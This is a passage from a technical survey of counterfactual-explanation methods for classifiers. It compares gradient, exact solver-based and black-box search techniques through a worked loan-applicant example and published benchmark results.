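ENC is the compressing half of an autoencoder, and the $x_k^j$ are the $K$ examples whose encodings are nearest to the query point's, among those the model assigns to class $j$. The method picks the class with the nearest prototype, excluding the original class. If no encoder is available, the method uses a single nearby example from the class as the prototype.

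Suppose the loan applicant's prototype is the typical approved applicant from the previous section, with an income of 35, a debt of 10 and 3 applications. If the objective contains only the squared L2 distance in MAD units and the prototype term with θ = 1, its minimum is halfway between the applicant and the prototype, at an income of 32.5, a debt of 11 and 3.5 applications. The score there is 1.625 − 1.10 − 0.525 = 0. The search reaches an approval without using the lender's formula, but it changes all three features and gives a fractional number of applications.

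Van Looveren and Klaise compared objectives on images of handwritten digits. Without the autoencoder and prototype terms, a search took 13.06 seconds and 5,158 gradient steps on average, mostly to find a workable $c$. Adding the prototype term cut this to 3.06 seconds and 835 steps. Then dropping the term for the model's prediction cut the time to 1.93 seconds. These reductions matter more when a program can only query the model, because estimating one gradient for a 28 × 28 image then takes 1,568 queries.

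The prototype searches also did better on a realism measure that Van Looveren and Klaise introduced, which checks whether an autoencoder trained only on the new class rebuilds the counterfactual better than one trained only on the original class. However, this measure is close to what the prototype term optimizes, so the improvement is weak evidence that people would find the results more realistic. The plain objective still gave the sparsest counterfactuals.

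### Decision trees

Gradient methods need a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, but a decision tree's output stays constant between sudden jumps. Suppose a lender's tree approves applicants with an income above 35 and a debt of at most 10. For an applicant with an income of 30, a slightly higher income does not change the output, so the gradient is zero and does not indicate which way the search should move.

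Lucic, Haned and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, replace each yes-or-no split with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The split "income above θ" becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sigma(\text{income} - \theta)}},$$

and the model multiplies these values along each path through the tree. In a tree ensemble, a softmax function with a sharpness setting τ turns the combined outputs of the trees into probabilities. With σ = 0.5, raising the applicant's income from 30 to 31 lifts the value of the income split from 0.076 to 0.119, so the gradient now points towards a higher income. With σ = 5, the value at 30 is about 10⁻¹¹ and the gradient has almost vanished again.

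A small σ gives a useful gradient but a less accurate copy of the tree. Someone with an income of 36 and a debt of 9 passes both splits, yet with σ = 0.5 the smoothed tree gives an approval probability of only 0.39. FOCUS therefore uses the smoothed model only to choose the search direction and checks every candidate on the original trees. The prediction term stays active until the original model changes its decision, and after that the search only reduces the distance. In the experiments, the smoothed models disagreed with the originals on up to 30% of cases.

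Lucic and colleagues' method, FOCUS, found a valid counterfactual for every instance in all 42 of their test settings. However, they had chosen σ, τ and the other settings partly by that criterion, so a user may not get the same result without tuning. They also compared FOCUS with feature tweaking, an earlier method that moves an input just far enough to reach a different leaf in one of the trees. FOCUS found closer counterfactuals on average in 20 of 36 comparisons and feature tweaking in 8, with no significant difference in the other 8. Feature tweaking can fail on an ensemble because flipping one tree may not flip the overall vote, but it usually did better on single trees, where it can check every leaf. The experiments did not include categorical features.

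### Where the search can fail

Gradient descent only follows the slope at its current position, so it can miss a closer counterfactual. Suppose the lender's model adds a bonus of 0.2 to the score of anyone whose debt is 11 or less, through a steep but smooth step. Paying off 1 thousand would then be enough, since 1.50 − 1.10 − 0.60 + 0.20 = 0, and the distance would be 0.25. But the step is still flat at a debt of 12, so a search starting from the applicant's own data can settle on the raise of nearly 6, at a distance of almost 0.60. A search starting from a debt of 10 could find the closer counterfactual.

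Random restarts reduce this problem but are not guaranteed to solve it. Wachter and colleagues hoped that different local minima could also provide diverse counterfactuals. Russell points out that for linear models the objective has only one minimum, so every restart on the lender's original formula leads to the same raise. Most later methods, including DiCE, instead add explicit terms or constraints for diversity.

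Wachter and colleagues considered the choice of optimizer relatively unimportant and used Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* reports that Adam sometimes stayed stuck at the starting point, and switches to gradient descent with momentum in those cases. *Learning to Initialize Gradient Descent Using Gradient Descent* (2020) trains a model to propose starting points. On handwritten digits, these starting points led to sparser pertinent negatives than random ones did in the same number of steps. On HELOC, a credit data set, no search found any pertinent negatives, which does not prove that none exist. Failed searches remain a problem in recent work. *GradCFA* (2026) adds random noise to some features and repeats the search whenever the final loss is too high.

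Categorical features are also difficult because gradient descent moves through values between the categories. *GradCFA* penalizes a result if a feature's option values do not sum to 1. But half renting and half owning also sums to 1, so a program still has to round the result and check the decision again. Van Looveren and Klaise place the categories on a line, using distances they infer from the data or the model's predictions, and round to the nearest category before each check. Clamping, which Wachter and colleagues used for race, always gives valid values but needs a run for each combination, so ten yes-or-no features would require 1,024 runs.

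Some columns mix numbers with codes. In the credit data that Russell used, the column for months since a person's last late payment also contains codes such as −7 for "condition not met" and −8 for "no usable" records. A gradient step from 1 towards −7 would treat the code as a very recent late payment. Russell gives each code its own yes-or-no variable and requires the column to hold either an ordinary number or exactly one code. For a linear model, a solver can enforce that rule exactly, whereas gradient descent can only penalize violations.

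## How hard is it to find the smallest change, and when can it be found exactly?

A gradient search finds a counterfactual but doesn't prove that it is the closest. An *exact method* finds the closest counterfactual under a stated distance and constraints, and proves that none is closer. How much computation this proof takes depends mainly on the kind of model.

### Easy and hard models

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. They ask whether a decision can be flipped by changing at most $k$ features. A fast way to answer this question is also a fast way to find the smallest number of changes, by trying $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on.

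For a linear model, you can find the fewest changes that flip a decision by sorting the features by how much changing each would help, then changing them in that order until the decision flips. Suppose a lender scores 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home and 2 for savings, subtracts 5 for a past default and 3 from everyone, and approves scores of 0 or more. An applicant with savings and a past default but no job or home scores 2 − 5 − 3 = −6. She would gain 5 points without the default, 4 with a job and 3 with a home. The best single change brings her to −1 and the best two bring her to 3, so she needs two changes. There is no need to try other pairs, because each change adds the same number of points whatever else changes.

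The smallest change is also easy to find for a single decision tree. Each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, corresponds to a box in the input space. A program can visit every leaf that gives the desired decision, compute the closest point in each box and keep the closest one overall. For each numerical feature, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, take the middle one of the box's lower bound, its upper bound and the person's present value. The tree in the previous section approved applicants with an income above 35 and a debt of at most 10, so it has one approving leaf. The loan applicant's income changes from 30 to 35, the middle of 30, 35 and infinity, and her debt changes from 12 to 10, the middle of minus infinity, 10 and 12. The tree ignores recent applications, so they stay at 4.

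For neural networks with several layers, Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether changing at most $k$ features can flip the output is *NP-complete*. A program can check a proposed change quickly, but a method that answered the question quickly in every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof uses one of these problems, vertex cover, which is like placing at most $k$ cameras at a city's junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. A network can imitate any logical circuit, so someone could build one with a yes-or-no feature for each junction that outputs yes exactly when every street has a camera. Starting from no cameras, any change of at most $k$ features that flips the output is a valid placement. A fast method for finding the smallest change would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

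The proof holds even for networks with only a few layers. But it concerns the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that it may not describe how hard the problem is for a typical network.

Finding the closest counterfactual is also hard for tree ensembles, although it is easy for a single tree. According to Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, Cui and colleagues proved this in *Optimal Action Extraction for Random Forests and Boosted Trees* (2015) by reduction from DNF-MAXSAT. In that problem, the task is to choose truth values that satisfy as many as possible of a list of conditions such as "A and B and not C". A tree can represent this condition by testing A, B and C and voting yes only if A and B are true and C is false. A forest with one tree per condition then counts how many conditions an input satisfies, and adding trees that always vote yes or always vote no changes how many must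 be satisfied for a majority. Finding any input that the forest accepts, at any distance, is therefore hard in the worst case. With real data, finding a valid counterfactual is usually easy, because any past applicant whom the forest approves is one, but finding the closest is still difficult.

### Three trees and a vote

Suppose a lender replaces its formula with three small trees that decide by majority. One approves incomes above 35, one approves debts of at most 10, and one approves at most 2 recent applications. The loan applicant, with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 4 applications, gets no votes. The three thresholds cut the input space into eight cells, and every input in a cell gets the same decision. With the same MADs as before (10 for income, 4 for debt and 1 for applications), the cheapest way into each cell costs:

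| Income above 35 | Debt at most 10 | At most 2 applications | Votes | Decision | Cost (L1, MAD units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | refused | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | refused | 0.5 |
| no | yes | no | 1 | refused | 0.5 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | refused | 2.0 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | approved | 1.0 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | approved | 2.5 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | approved | 2.5 |
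| yes | yes | yes | 3 | approved | 3.0 |

No single change wins a majority of the three votes. The closest counterfactual is an income just above 35 with a debt of 10, at a distance of 1.0. Feature tweaking finds nothing, because flipping one tree gives her only one vote. Strictly speaking, there is no closest point, because any income above 35 could be slightly lower and still be above 35. Exact methods deal with this by adding a tiny margin to the threshold or by measuring the distance to the edge of the cell.

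Eight cells are easy to list, but the number grows quickly. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has $32^{100}$ combinations of leaves, about $10^{150}$. Many of these are impossible, for example because one tree requires an income above 40 and another requires one below 35. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the possible combinations in forests trained on small data sets and found more than a million after only a handful of trees. An exact method therefore has to rule out large groups of cells without checking each one.

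### Integer programs for linear models

Sorting is enough for a linear model only if every feature can vary independently. In real data, some features take only whole values, categories exclude one another, and some features can move in only one direction. Ustun et al. and Russell therefore each write the problem for linear models as an *integer program*, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

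Take the lender's original formula again, and suppose the applicant's employer pays in grades, so that her income can rise only in steps of 4. If $u$ is the raise, $v$ the reduction in debt and $w$ the reduction in applications, the program is

$$\min\; 0.1u + 0.25v + w \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.05u + 0.10v + 0.15w \geq 0.30,$$

with $u \in \{0, 4, 8, \dots\}$, $v \geq 0$ and $w \in \{0, 1, 2, 3, 4\}$.

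A solver usually handles such programs by *branch and bound*. It first ignores the steps, which gives the familiar raise of 6 at a cost of 0.60. No permitted answer can cost less. Since 6 isn't a multiple of 4, the solver splits the problem in two. With a raise of at most 4, the cheapest answer is a raise of 4 and a debt reduction of 1, which costs 0.65. With a raise of at least 8, every answer costs at least 0.80. The solver can therefore discard the second case and stop with a proven optimum of 0.65, without trying any reduction in applications.

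Ustun and colleagues use such constraints to hold constant the features that nobody can change and to restrict how others can change. For example, education level can only rise. Russell also uses them to produce several different counterfactuals.

### MACE

MACE, introduced in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi et al., 2020), uses a satisfiability solver instead. It translates the model, the distance and any rules about feasible inputs into logical formulas, and the solver determines whether any feasible input within a distance $\delta$ of the person gets a different decision. If so, MACE tries a smaller $\delta$, and if not, a larger one.

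For the three trees, the search can start with the range from 0 to 3.0, because making all three changes is certain to work and has a total size of 3.0. At $\delta = 1.5$ the solver finds the raise combined with the debt reduction. At 0.75 it proves that no approved input exists. It finds one at 1.125 but none at 0.9375, so after four steps the size of the smallest change that works lies between those two values. After twelve steps the remaining range is narrower than 0.001.

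MACE can explain any model that can be written as a logical formula, and a negative answer proves that no counterfactual exists within the distance searched. Its results are exact only up to a chosen tolerance, though. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) ran it with a tolerance of 0.001. On a spam filter with 10 trees, its counterfactuals were 7.6 times as far from the original input as the optimal ones, presumably because the best changes were tiny compared with the tolerance. On forests of 100 trees, its counterfactuals were within a factor of 1.2 of the optimum on four data sets, but it exceeded the 900-second limit on the other four.

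### OCEAN

Parmentier and Vidal's own method, OCEAN, is an integer program for tree ensembles. Some of its constraints describe the path through each tree. For every tree $t$ and depth $d$ there is a binary *branch* variable $\lambda_{td}$, which is 1 if the counterfactual goes left at that depth and 0 if it goes right. One unit of *flow* enters each tree at the root, and the variables $y_{tv}$ record how much of it reaches each node $v$:

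$$y_{t,\text{root}} = 1, \qquad y_{tv} = y_{t,\text{left}(v)} + y_{t,\text{right}(v)},$$

$$\sum_{v \text{ at depth } d} y_{t,\text{left}(v)} \leq \lambda_{td}, \qquad \sum_{v \text{ at depth } d} y_{t,\text{right}(v)} \leq 1 - \lambda_{td}.$$

At each depth, the branch variable blocks either all the left branches or all the right ones. The whole unit of flow therefore follows one path to one leaf, and the $y$ variables equal 0 or 1 even though the program allows fractions. OCEAN adds up the chosen leaves' contributions to each class and requires the desired class to have the highest total.

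Other constraints ensure that the chosen paths are all consistent with one set of feature values. Suppose a fourth tree splits on income at 40. OCEAN then has one variable for whether income exceeds 35 and another for whether it exceeds 40, and the first cannot be smaller than the second. Going right at 40 in the fourth tree forces the variable for 35 to be 1, while going left at 35 in the first tree forces it to be 0, so no solution can combine the two paths.

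OCEAN needs only one binary variable per tree and depth level to describe the paths, or 500 for a forest of 100 trees with a depth of 5. The earlier integer program by Cui and colleagues needs one per leaf, up to 3,200 for the same forest, and more for each interval of each numerical feature. On the Adult data set of census records, the older program had 163,605 non-zero terms in its constraints and OCEAN had 18,330. With trees of depth 8, the counts rose to about 3.2 million and 128,000.

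In a test on eight data sets, with 100 trees of depth 5, OCEAN took 0.5 to 3.0 seconds per explanation on average. The older program was slightly faster on one data set, the COMPAS data on reoffending, but exceeded 900 seconds on two. Users can add rules to OCEAN, for example that age can't fall, or that someone with fifteen years of employment must be over 30.

### Plausibility from an isolation forest

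The closest counterfactual can be unlike any real case, because a forest's decisions are fairly arbitrary where it had little training data. Parmentier and Vidal keep OCEAN away from such regions with an *isolation forest*, a set of trees that split the data at random. Random splits usually separate an unusual case from the rest after a few steps, while a typical case takes many more, so the average depth a case reaches measures how ordinary it is.

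They train the isolation forest on cases from the desired class and add its trees $\mathcal{T}_I$ to the program, using the same path constraints as for the model's own trees. One more constraint then requires a minimum average depth $\delta$:

$$\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_I} \sum_{v \text{ a leaf of } t} d_{tv}\, y_{tv} \;\geq\; \delta\, |\mathcal{T}_I|,$$

where $d_{tv}$ is the depth of leaf $v$. They set $\delta$ so that 10% of the training cases would fail the test. These are some of their results:

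| Data set | Plausible without the constraint | Average cost without it | Average cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 0% | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| German credit | 25% | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Adult | 55% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Spam | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the constraint, every counterfactual is plausible, but only in the sense that it passes the program's test. Parmentier and Vidal argue that the larger change is not a real trade-off, because a nearby target that misleads people does not help them reach any goal. That is a good argument when the goal is advice, but in an audit the constraint would hide how small and odd a change can flip the credit card model's decision.

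### MaxSAT and constraint programming

Raevskaya and Lehtonen, in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forests with MaxSAT* (2025), write the problem as a list of logical statements. A solution must satisfy all the *hard* statements but may violate *soft* ones for a penalty. For the three trees, the main hard statement is that at least two of them approve. The soft statements describe the applicant as she is: income at most 35 (penalty 0.5), debt above 10 (penalty 0.5) and more than 2 applications (penalty 2.0). The lowest-penalty way to get two approvals is to violate the statements about income and debt, for a total of 1.0. If another tree split on income at 40, another soft statement, with a penalty of 0.5, would cover the stretch from 35 to 40, so the penalties always add up to the L1 distance.

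This works well with *hard voting*, where each tree casts one vote, because the solver only has to count votes. In *soft voting*, each leaf contributes a score, such as a 70% probability of repayment, and the model adds up the trees' scores. Translating sums of decimal numbers into pure logic takes far more statements than counting votes does.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) extends the MaxSAT method to soft voting and introduces a new method, CPCF. CPCF uses *constraint programming*, in which each variable has a finite list of possible values and the solver keeps deleting values that can't be part of a solution. For income, these values are the intervals between the ensemble's thresholds, since the model treats all incomes within an interval alike. With thresholds at 35 and 40, the income variable has three values, and a lookup table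 gives their costs as 0, 0.5 and 1.0.

Suppose the solver has found a counterfactual at distance 1.0 for the three trees and is looking for a closer one. Having at most 2 applications adds 2.0 to the distance by itself, so the solver rules out that value. The third tree must then refuse, so the other two must both approve, which again gives a distance of 1.0. This proves that no closer counterfactual exists, and the solver didn't have to list the eight cells. The lookup table also makes it easier to switch to a different distance measure, because only its entries change, whereas switching OCEAN to L2 turns a linear program into a quadratic one.

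### How the exact methods compare

Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF, OCEAN, MaxSAT and MACE on ten data sets, using hard-voting and soft-voting random forests and XGBoost, a widely used kind of boosted tree ensemble. Their standard ensemble had 100 trees of depth at most 5. They also varied the depth from 3 to 8 and the number of trees from 10 to 500. Each search had a limit of 900 seconds, which included building the optimization problem.

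| Ensemble | Fastest to a proven optimum | The other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, hard voting | MaxSAT | CPCF is competitive and copes better with more trees |
| Random forest, soft voting | CPCF | OCEAN is about as fast if building time doesn't count |
| XGBoost | CPCF | MACE does not support it |

On the standard ensembles, both CPCF and OCEAN found solutions and proved them optimal for more than 99% of queries. For soft-voting forests, the median time ranged across data sets from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for CPCF and from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. CPCF was slowest on the spam data, which has 57 numerical features. MaxSAT and MACE ran out of time so often that Khouna and colleagues left them out of the comparison of L0, L1 and L2. CPCF also reached good solutions sooner than OCEAN, which helps if a user has to stop the search early.

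Much of the difference in running time between CPCF and OCEAN comes from building the optimization problem. A lender that explains thousands of decisions by the same ensemble could build the problem once and reuse it, and OCEAN would then be a reasonable choice. Khouna and colleagues also fitted a small decision diagram that recommends a method based on the properties of the data set and ensemble. It picks the fastest method in 88% of cases, but they measured this on the same results they used to fit it, so it may do worse on new ensembles.

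Plausibility constraints slowed the search more in the 2026 comparison than in the earlier work. Parmentier and Vidal had found that an isolation forest roughly doubled OCEAN's running time. In the 2026 tests, it made OCEAN 1.7 to 5.3 times slower and CPCF 2.4 to 11 times slower. CPCF was still faster on every data set, with median times of 9 to 43 seconds.

### How far heuristics overshoot

With exact answers, researchers can measure how much larger than necessary other methods' changes are. Parmentier and Vidal did this for feature tweaking on forests of 100 trees with a depth of 5. On six data sets, its counterfactuals were 1.4 to 31.7 times as far away as the optimal ones, and on three of those the factor was above 10. On the other two data sets, it found no valid counterfactual for anyone. It was also no faster than the exact method, taking 3 to 29 seconds on average.

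In the example of the loan applicant and the three trees, the optimal cost of 1.0 is equivalent to a raise of 10,000, so a method that overshot by a factor of 10 would recommend a change equivalent to a raise of 100,000. The largest factor comes from a data set on online news, where the optimal changes are so small that even a modest absolute error gives a large ratio. The figures also cover only one heuristic, and the experiments with FOCUS did not measure the distance to the optimum.

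Khouna and colleagues stress that the errors may be uneven. One applicant may get a nearly minimal change and another may get one far larger than she needs, and neither can tell which she got.

LIRE, the fast approximate method of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, has a more predictable running time. It searches only the cells that contain a real case, so it never checks more cells than there are cases in the data. Suppose the lender's data include an approved applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and 4 applications. Copying that person would require our applicant to make a change of size 2.0. LIRE instead finds the closest point in the same cell, an income just above 35 with a debt of 10, which is the smallest possible change, of size 1.0. If the data contained nobody in that cell, LIRE would skip it and return a change of size 2.5 or more.

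On axis-aligned forests, in which each split tests one feature, LIRE took at most 1.3 seconds, even with 1,000 trees and 2,400 features. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada consider its answers good approximations. But in their comparison with OCEAN under L2 distance, LIRE's counterfactuals were about twice as far away as the optimum on two data sets and 11 times as far on the spam data, where even feature tweaking came closer. On the other six forests, OCEAN did not finish within 500 seconds, so LIRE's error there is unknown.

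These time-outs occurred on different forests from the ones that Parmentier and Vidal report searching in seconds. Parmentier and Vidal limited their trees to a depth of 8, and so to 256 leaves, as did Khouna and colleagues. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada let the trees grow fully, which gave most of their forests hundreds or thousands of leaves per tree. They also used a single processor core, while Parmentier and Vidal used four threads. The evidence that exact search takes only seconds therefore applies to ensembles of shallow trees, not yet to forests of fully grown ones.

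### Neural networks

Exact search is also possible for small neural networks that use *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If someone fixes which units are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore write the network as an integer program with a binary variable $\delta$ for each unit. If $z$ is the unit's input, $\hat z$ its output, and $l$ and $u$ are bounds on $z$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the constraints are

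$$\hat z \geq 0, \qquad \hat z \geq z, \qquad \hat z \leq u\,\delta, \qquad \hat z \leq z - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

With $\delta = 1$ the constraints force $\hat z = z$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $\hat z = 0$. If the bounds show that a unit is always on or always off, the solver doesn't have to branch on it. One version of the method therefore starts by searching very close to the person, where the inputs can vary little and the bounds are tight, and doubles the distance until it finds a counterfactual. It then narrows the distance down as MACE does.

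On a network with two layers of 10 units, this approach was much faster than MACE. It was also faster than DiCE and found closer counterfactuals. DiCE found no counterfactual for 2 of 500 people in the Adult data. As networks got larger, DiCE's running time grew more slowly, but the exact method still gave much closer answers. However, rounding errors in the solver sometimes left the exact method with no answer or with one that was too far away, so its guarantee is less reliable in practice than in theory. The tests also covered only networks far smaller than those used for images or text.

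### What "optimal" does not promise

A proof of optimality doesn't show that the chosen distance and constraints suit the person. Suppose a lender uses the same three trees but has customers with very similar incomes, so that the income MAD is 2 instead of 10. Raising the applicant's income above 35 now adds 2.5 to the distance, and the proven optimum is a debt of 10 with 2 recent applications, at a distance of 2.5. She can't follow that advice, because she can't undo applications she has already sent. The raise with the debt reduction comes second, at a distance of 3.0.

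*Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Röber and Birbil, 2022) shows how constraints affect the counterfactuals found. It presents a single integer-programming framework for linear models, trees, tree ensembles and ReLU networks, and applies it to a linear model of credit risk. When the framework required only validity, closeness in L2 distance and consistent categories, the optimal counterfactual included a negative credit amount. After rules were added about which features a person can change, one of the proposed counterfactuals changed only the person's age. The combinations became sensible only when counterfactuals also had to lie close to real cases with the desired outcome, and these counterfactuals changed more features.

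Constraints can also rule out every counterfactual. If the applicant can't raise her income or undo past applications, only the debt tree can approve her, so she has no valid counterfactual. An exact method can prove this, but a failed gradient search cannot. Maragno and colleagues suggest adding constraints one at a time to see which one makes the problem impossible.

Parmentier and Vidal argue that optimal explanations are preferable partly because they are deterministic, meaning the answer depends on the definition and not on the method used to find it. This holds only when there is a single optimum. If the lender measures distance by L0, all three ways of winning two votes change two features, so they tie. Two exact solvers could then return different explanations for the same applicant, both provably optimal.

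## How are counterfactuals found when the model can only be queried?

The methods in the last two sections mostly need the model's gradients, trees or weights. But people often have only *black-box access*, meaning they can submit an input and see the output but nothing else, for example because a company offers its model through a web service. In *GeCo*, Schleich and Zhang (2021) use the term strictly, excluding methods that read the model's code to compute a gradient or to write the model as a logical formula, even if the methods' creators call them black-box.

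A black-box method works with any kind of model, so it keeps working if the lender replaces its formula with a forest. But when features are numerical, no finite number of queries can show that every closer input would also be refused, so none of the methods below can prove that a counterfactual is the closest.

The number of queries matters because each one takes time. NICE, a search method described below, took an average of 15 milliseconds per explanation for neural networks and 573 for random forests, mainly because a forest takes longer to return a prediction. The owner of a web service may also charge for queries or limit them.

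### Growing Spheres

Growing Spheres, introduced by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, needs only the query point and the model's predictions. It aims to minimise the L2 distance from that point plus a penalty for each changed feature, handling the two terms one after the other.

The search first draws random points from a ball around the query point. If the model gives any of them the other decision, the search halves the radius and draws again, until it finds no such point. It then samples a thin layer around the ball, then the next layer out, and so on until a point gets the other decision. It keeps the closest such point in that layer. Finally, it reduces the number of changed features with the restoring procedure described earlier, starting with the smallest change and stopping just before the decision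 would flip back.

For the loan applicant with the original formula, suppose the search measures distance in MADs, starts with a radius of 1 and draws 10,000 points each time. The closest point the lender would approve is 0.46 away, so the search finds approvals at a radius of 1 and at 0.5 but none at 0.25. It then samples the layer between 0.25 and 0.5, where the lender approves a few dozen points. After 40,000 queries, the closest of these might have an income of 33.6, a debt of 10.9 and 3.9 applications, with a score of 0.005. Undoing the smallest change, the tenth of an application, would lower the score to −0.01 and lose the approval, so the search keeps all three changes.

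A coarser search can give a sparser answer. The paper's pseudocode moves outwards once before it samples the first layer, so a program that followed it literally would skip from 0.25 to 0.5. It might then return an income of 33.9, a debt of 10.8 and 3.9 applications, at a distance of 0.50 with a score of 0.03. That point has enough margin to restore the original number of applications, which leaves only two changes.

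Laugel and colleagues tested the method on a random forest that predicts from 58 features whether a news article will be widely shared. Of 11,893 explanations, 80% changed at most 9 features and none changed more than 17. Restoring features probably works better in this case than in the loan example because most small changes don't affect a forest's prediction.

Random sampling becomes less effective as the number of features grows. If the lender's form had 20 features but the formula still used only three, fewer than one in a hundred million points in the layer between 0.25 and 0.5 would be approved, so the search would miss them all and return a point much farther away. According to Brughmans and colleagues, Growing Spheres also can't handle categorical features.

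### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a *population* of candidates and improves it over several generations. *Mutation* changes a candidate at random, *crossover* combines two candidates, and the algorithm uses a score to choose which ones to keep. Schleich and Zhang's GeCo starts with only the query point and first tries changes to a single feature. It changes more features only in later generations, because an explanation with many changes is of little use to the person.

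GeCo takes new values from a database of real cases, choosing common values more often. An analyst can group features that belong together, such as postcode and city, and GeCo then copies their values together from the same case. Grouping also keeps the columns of a one-hot encoded category consistent. The analyst can also add rules, for example that a higher degree requires a higher age.

Each candidate $x'$ gets a score, and lower is better:

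$$\text{score}(x') = \begin{cases} d(x, x') & \text{if } M(x') > 0.5 \\ d(x, x') + 1 + (1 - M(x')) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model's output $M$ is between 0 and 1, and the distance $d$ is also at most 1, so every valid counterfactual scores better than every invalid candidate.

Suppose the lender's three trees decide by majority, and $M$ is the share of trees that approve. No single change is enough for approval, so GeCo's first generation contains only refusals. A candidate with an income of 40 gets one vote, and so does a candidate with a debt of 8. Crossover combines the best candidates for each set of changed features, which gives a candidate with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and a majority of the votes. An optional step then looks for values closer to the applicant's own, such as an income of 36 if someone in the database has it. GeCo stops when its best five candidates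 are all valid and none of them is new.

The votes help guide this search. If the lender revealed only "approved" or "refused", GeCo would give every refused candidate the same penalty and rank them by distance alone. It would then rank a raise to 31 above a raise to 40, although only the raise to 40 gains a vote.

On four data sets, GeCo tested between 15,300 and 62,800 candidates per explanation. In a separate test on decision trees, it took less than 300 milliseconds on average. On credit card data, its counterfactuals changed an average of 1.27 features, compared with 3.39 for MACE. They were also closer to the original input than MACE's, perhaps because of MACE's tolerance. GeCo is fast partly because it simplifies the model in advance for the features that stay fixed. This requires the model's code, so GeCo would be slower with only black-box access.

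Other genetic methods treat closeness, sparsity and realism as separate goals, which a later section covers.

### Starting from real cases

The simplest search through real cases, used by the What-If Tool, returns the most similar person who received the other decision, known as the *nearest unlike neighbour*. This counterfactual is always a real case, but it usually differs from the query point in many features.

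Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, measured how often good counterfactuals occur in 20 common data sets. They paired cases on opposite sides of a decision and called a counterfactual good if the two cases differed in at most two features. In nearly every data set, fewer than 1% of pairs met this standard, and most pairs differed in more than five features. In the German credit data, which had 177,000 pairs, the share of good counterfactuals rounded to 0%.

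This count is strict with numerical features, treating incomes of 30,000 and 30,001 as different, but Keane and Smyth report that good pairs remained rare when they treated values within 1% as equal. The share of good pairs also understates a person's options, since each person needs only one good match. In Keane and Smyth's blood alcohol data, only 1.5% of pairs were good, but with 19 million pairs and 9,291 cases, that is still dozens per case on average.

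Keane and Smyth reuse the good pairs. As *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises it, the method finds the stored pair most similar to the query point, copies the values that differ within the pair, and leaves the person's other values unchanged. Suppose the lender refused someone with an income of 28, a debt of 9 and 4 applications, and approved someone with the same debt and applications but an income of 37. The method would suggest an income of 37 to our applicant, which gives a score of 0.05. For an applicant with a debt of 14 and 4 applications, the same suggestion would give −0.15 and fail.

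### NICE

NICE, the method of Brughmans and colleagues, starts from the nearest unlike neighbour that the model classified correctly. To keep the counterfactual sparse, it copies the neighbour's values into the query point one feature at a time, each time choosing the feature with the highest *reward*, until the decision changes.

Suppose the applicant's neighbour has an income of 35, a debt of 10 and 3 applications, and repaid. The sparsity reward is the gain in score.

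| Step | Income to 35 | Debt to 10 | Applications to 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 | income |
| 2 | already copied | 0.15 | 0.10 | debt |

NICE returns an income of 35 with a debt of 10 after testing five candidates. A second version of the reward divides the gain by the added distance. With distance measured in MAD units, it leads to the same choices here, and Brughmans and colleagues found that the two versions often agree. A third version rewards realism. None of the three can find the raise to 36, because NICE only uses the neighbour's values.

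NICE always finds a counterfactual if the data contain at least one correctly classified case with the other decision. In the worst case, it copies every feature and returns the neighbour itself. If the neighbour differs in 20 features, the search needs at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 queries, plus the model's predictions for the training data, which the lender can compute once. But when NICE copies many features, it shows the applicant something close to another customer's record, and the What-If Tool's search always shows an actual record.

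Brughmans and colleagues compared NICE with six other methods on 40 data sets, using a neural network and a random forest for each, and explained 200 cases per model. The table gives the share of cases for which each method found a valid counterfactual and the average time per explanation.

| Method | Coverage, neural network | Coverage, random forest | Time, neural network | Time, random forest |
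|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, sparsity reward | 100% | 100% | 0.015 s | 0.57 s |
| What-If Tool search | 100% | 100% | 0.006 s | 0.10 s |
| Fernández-Loría and colleagues | 78% | 72% | 0.046 s | 1.5 s |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 77% | 68% | 19 s | 13 min |
| DiCE | 70% | 63% | 2.2 min | 34 min |
| Keane and Smyth | 63% | 48% | 0.026 s | 0.32 s |
| GeCo | 49% | 39% | 1.6 s | 6.5 s |

The version of NICE in the table also changed the fewest features of all the methods. The method of Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaces a person's feature values with the average or most common ones, so it always succeeds when replacing all of them leads to the desired decision.

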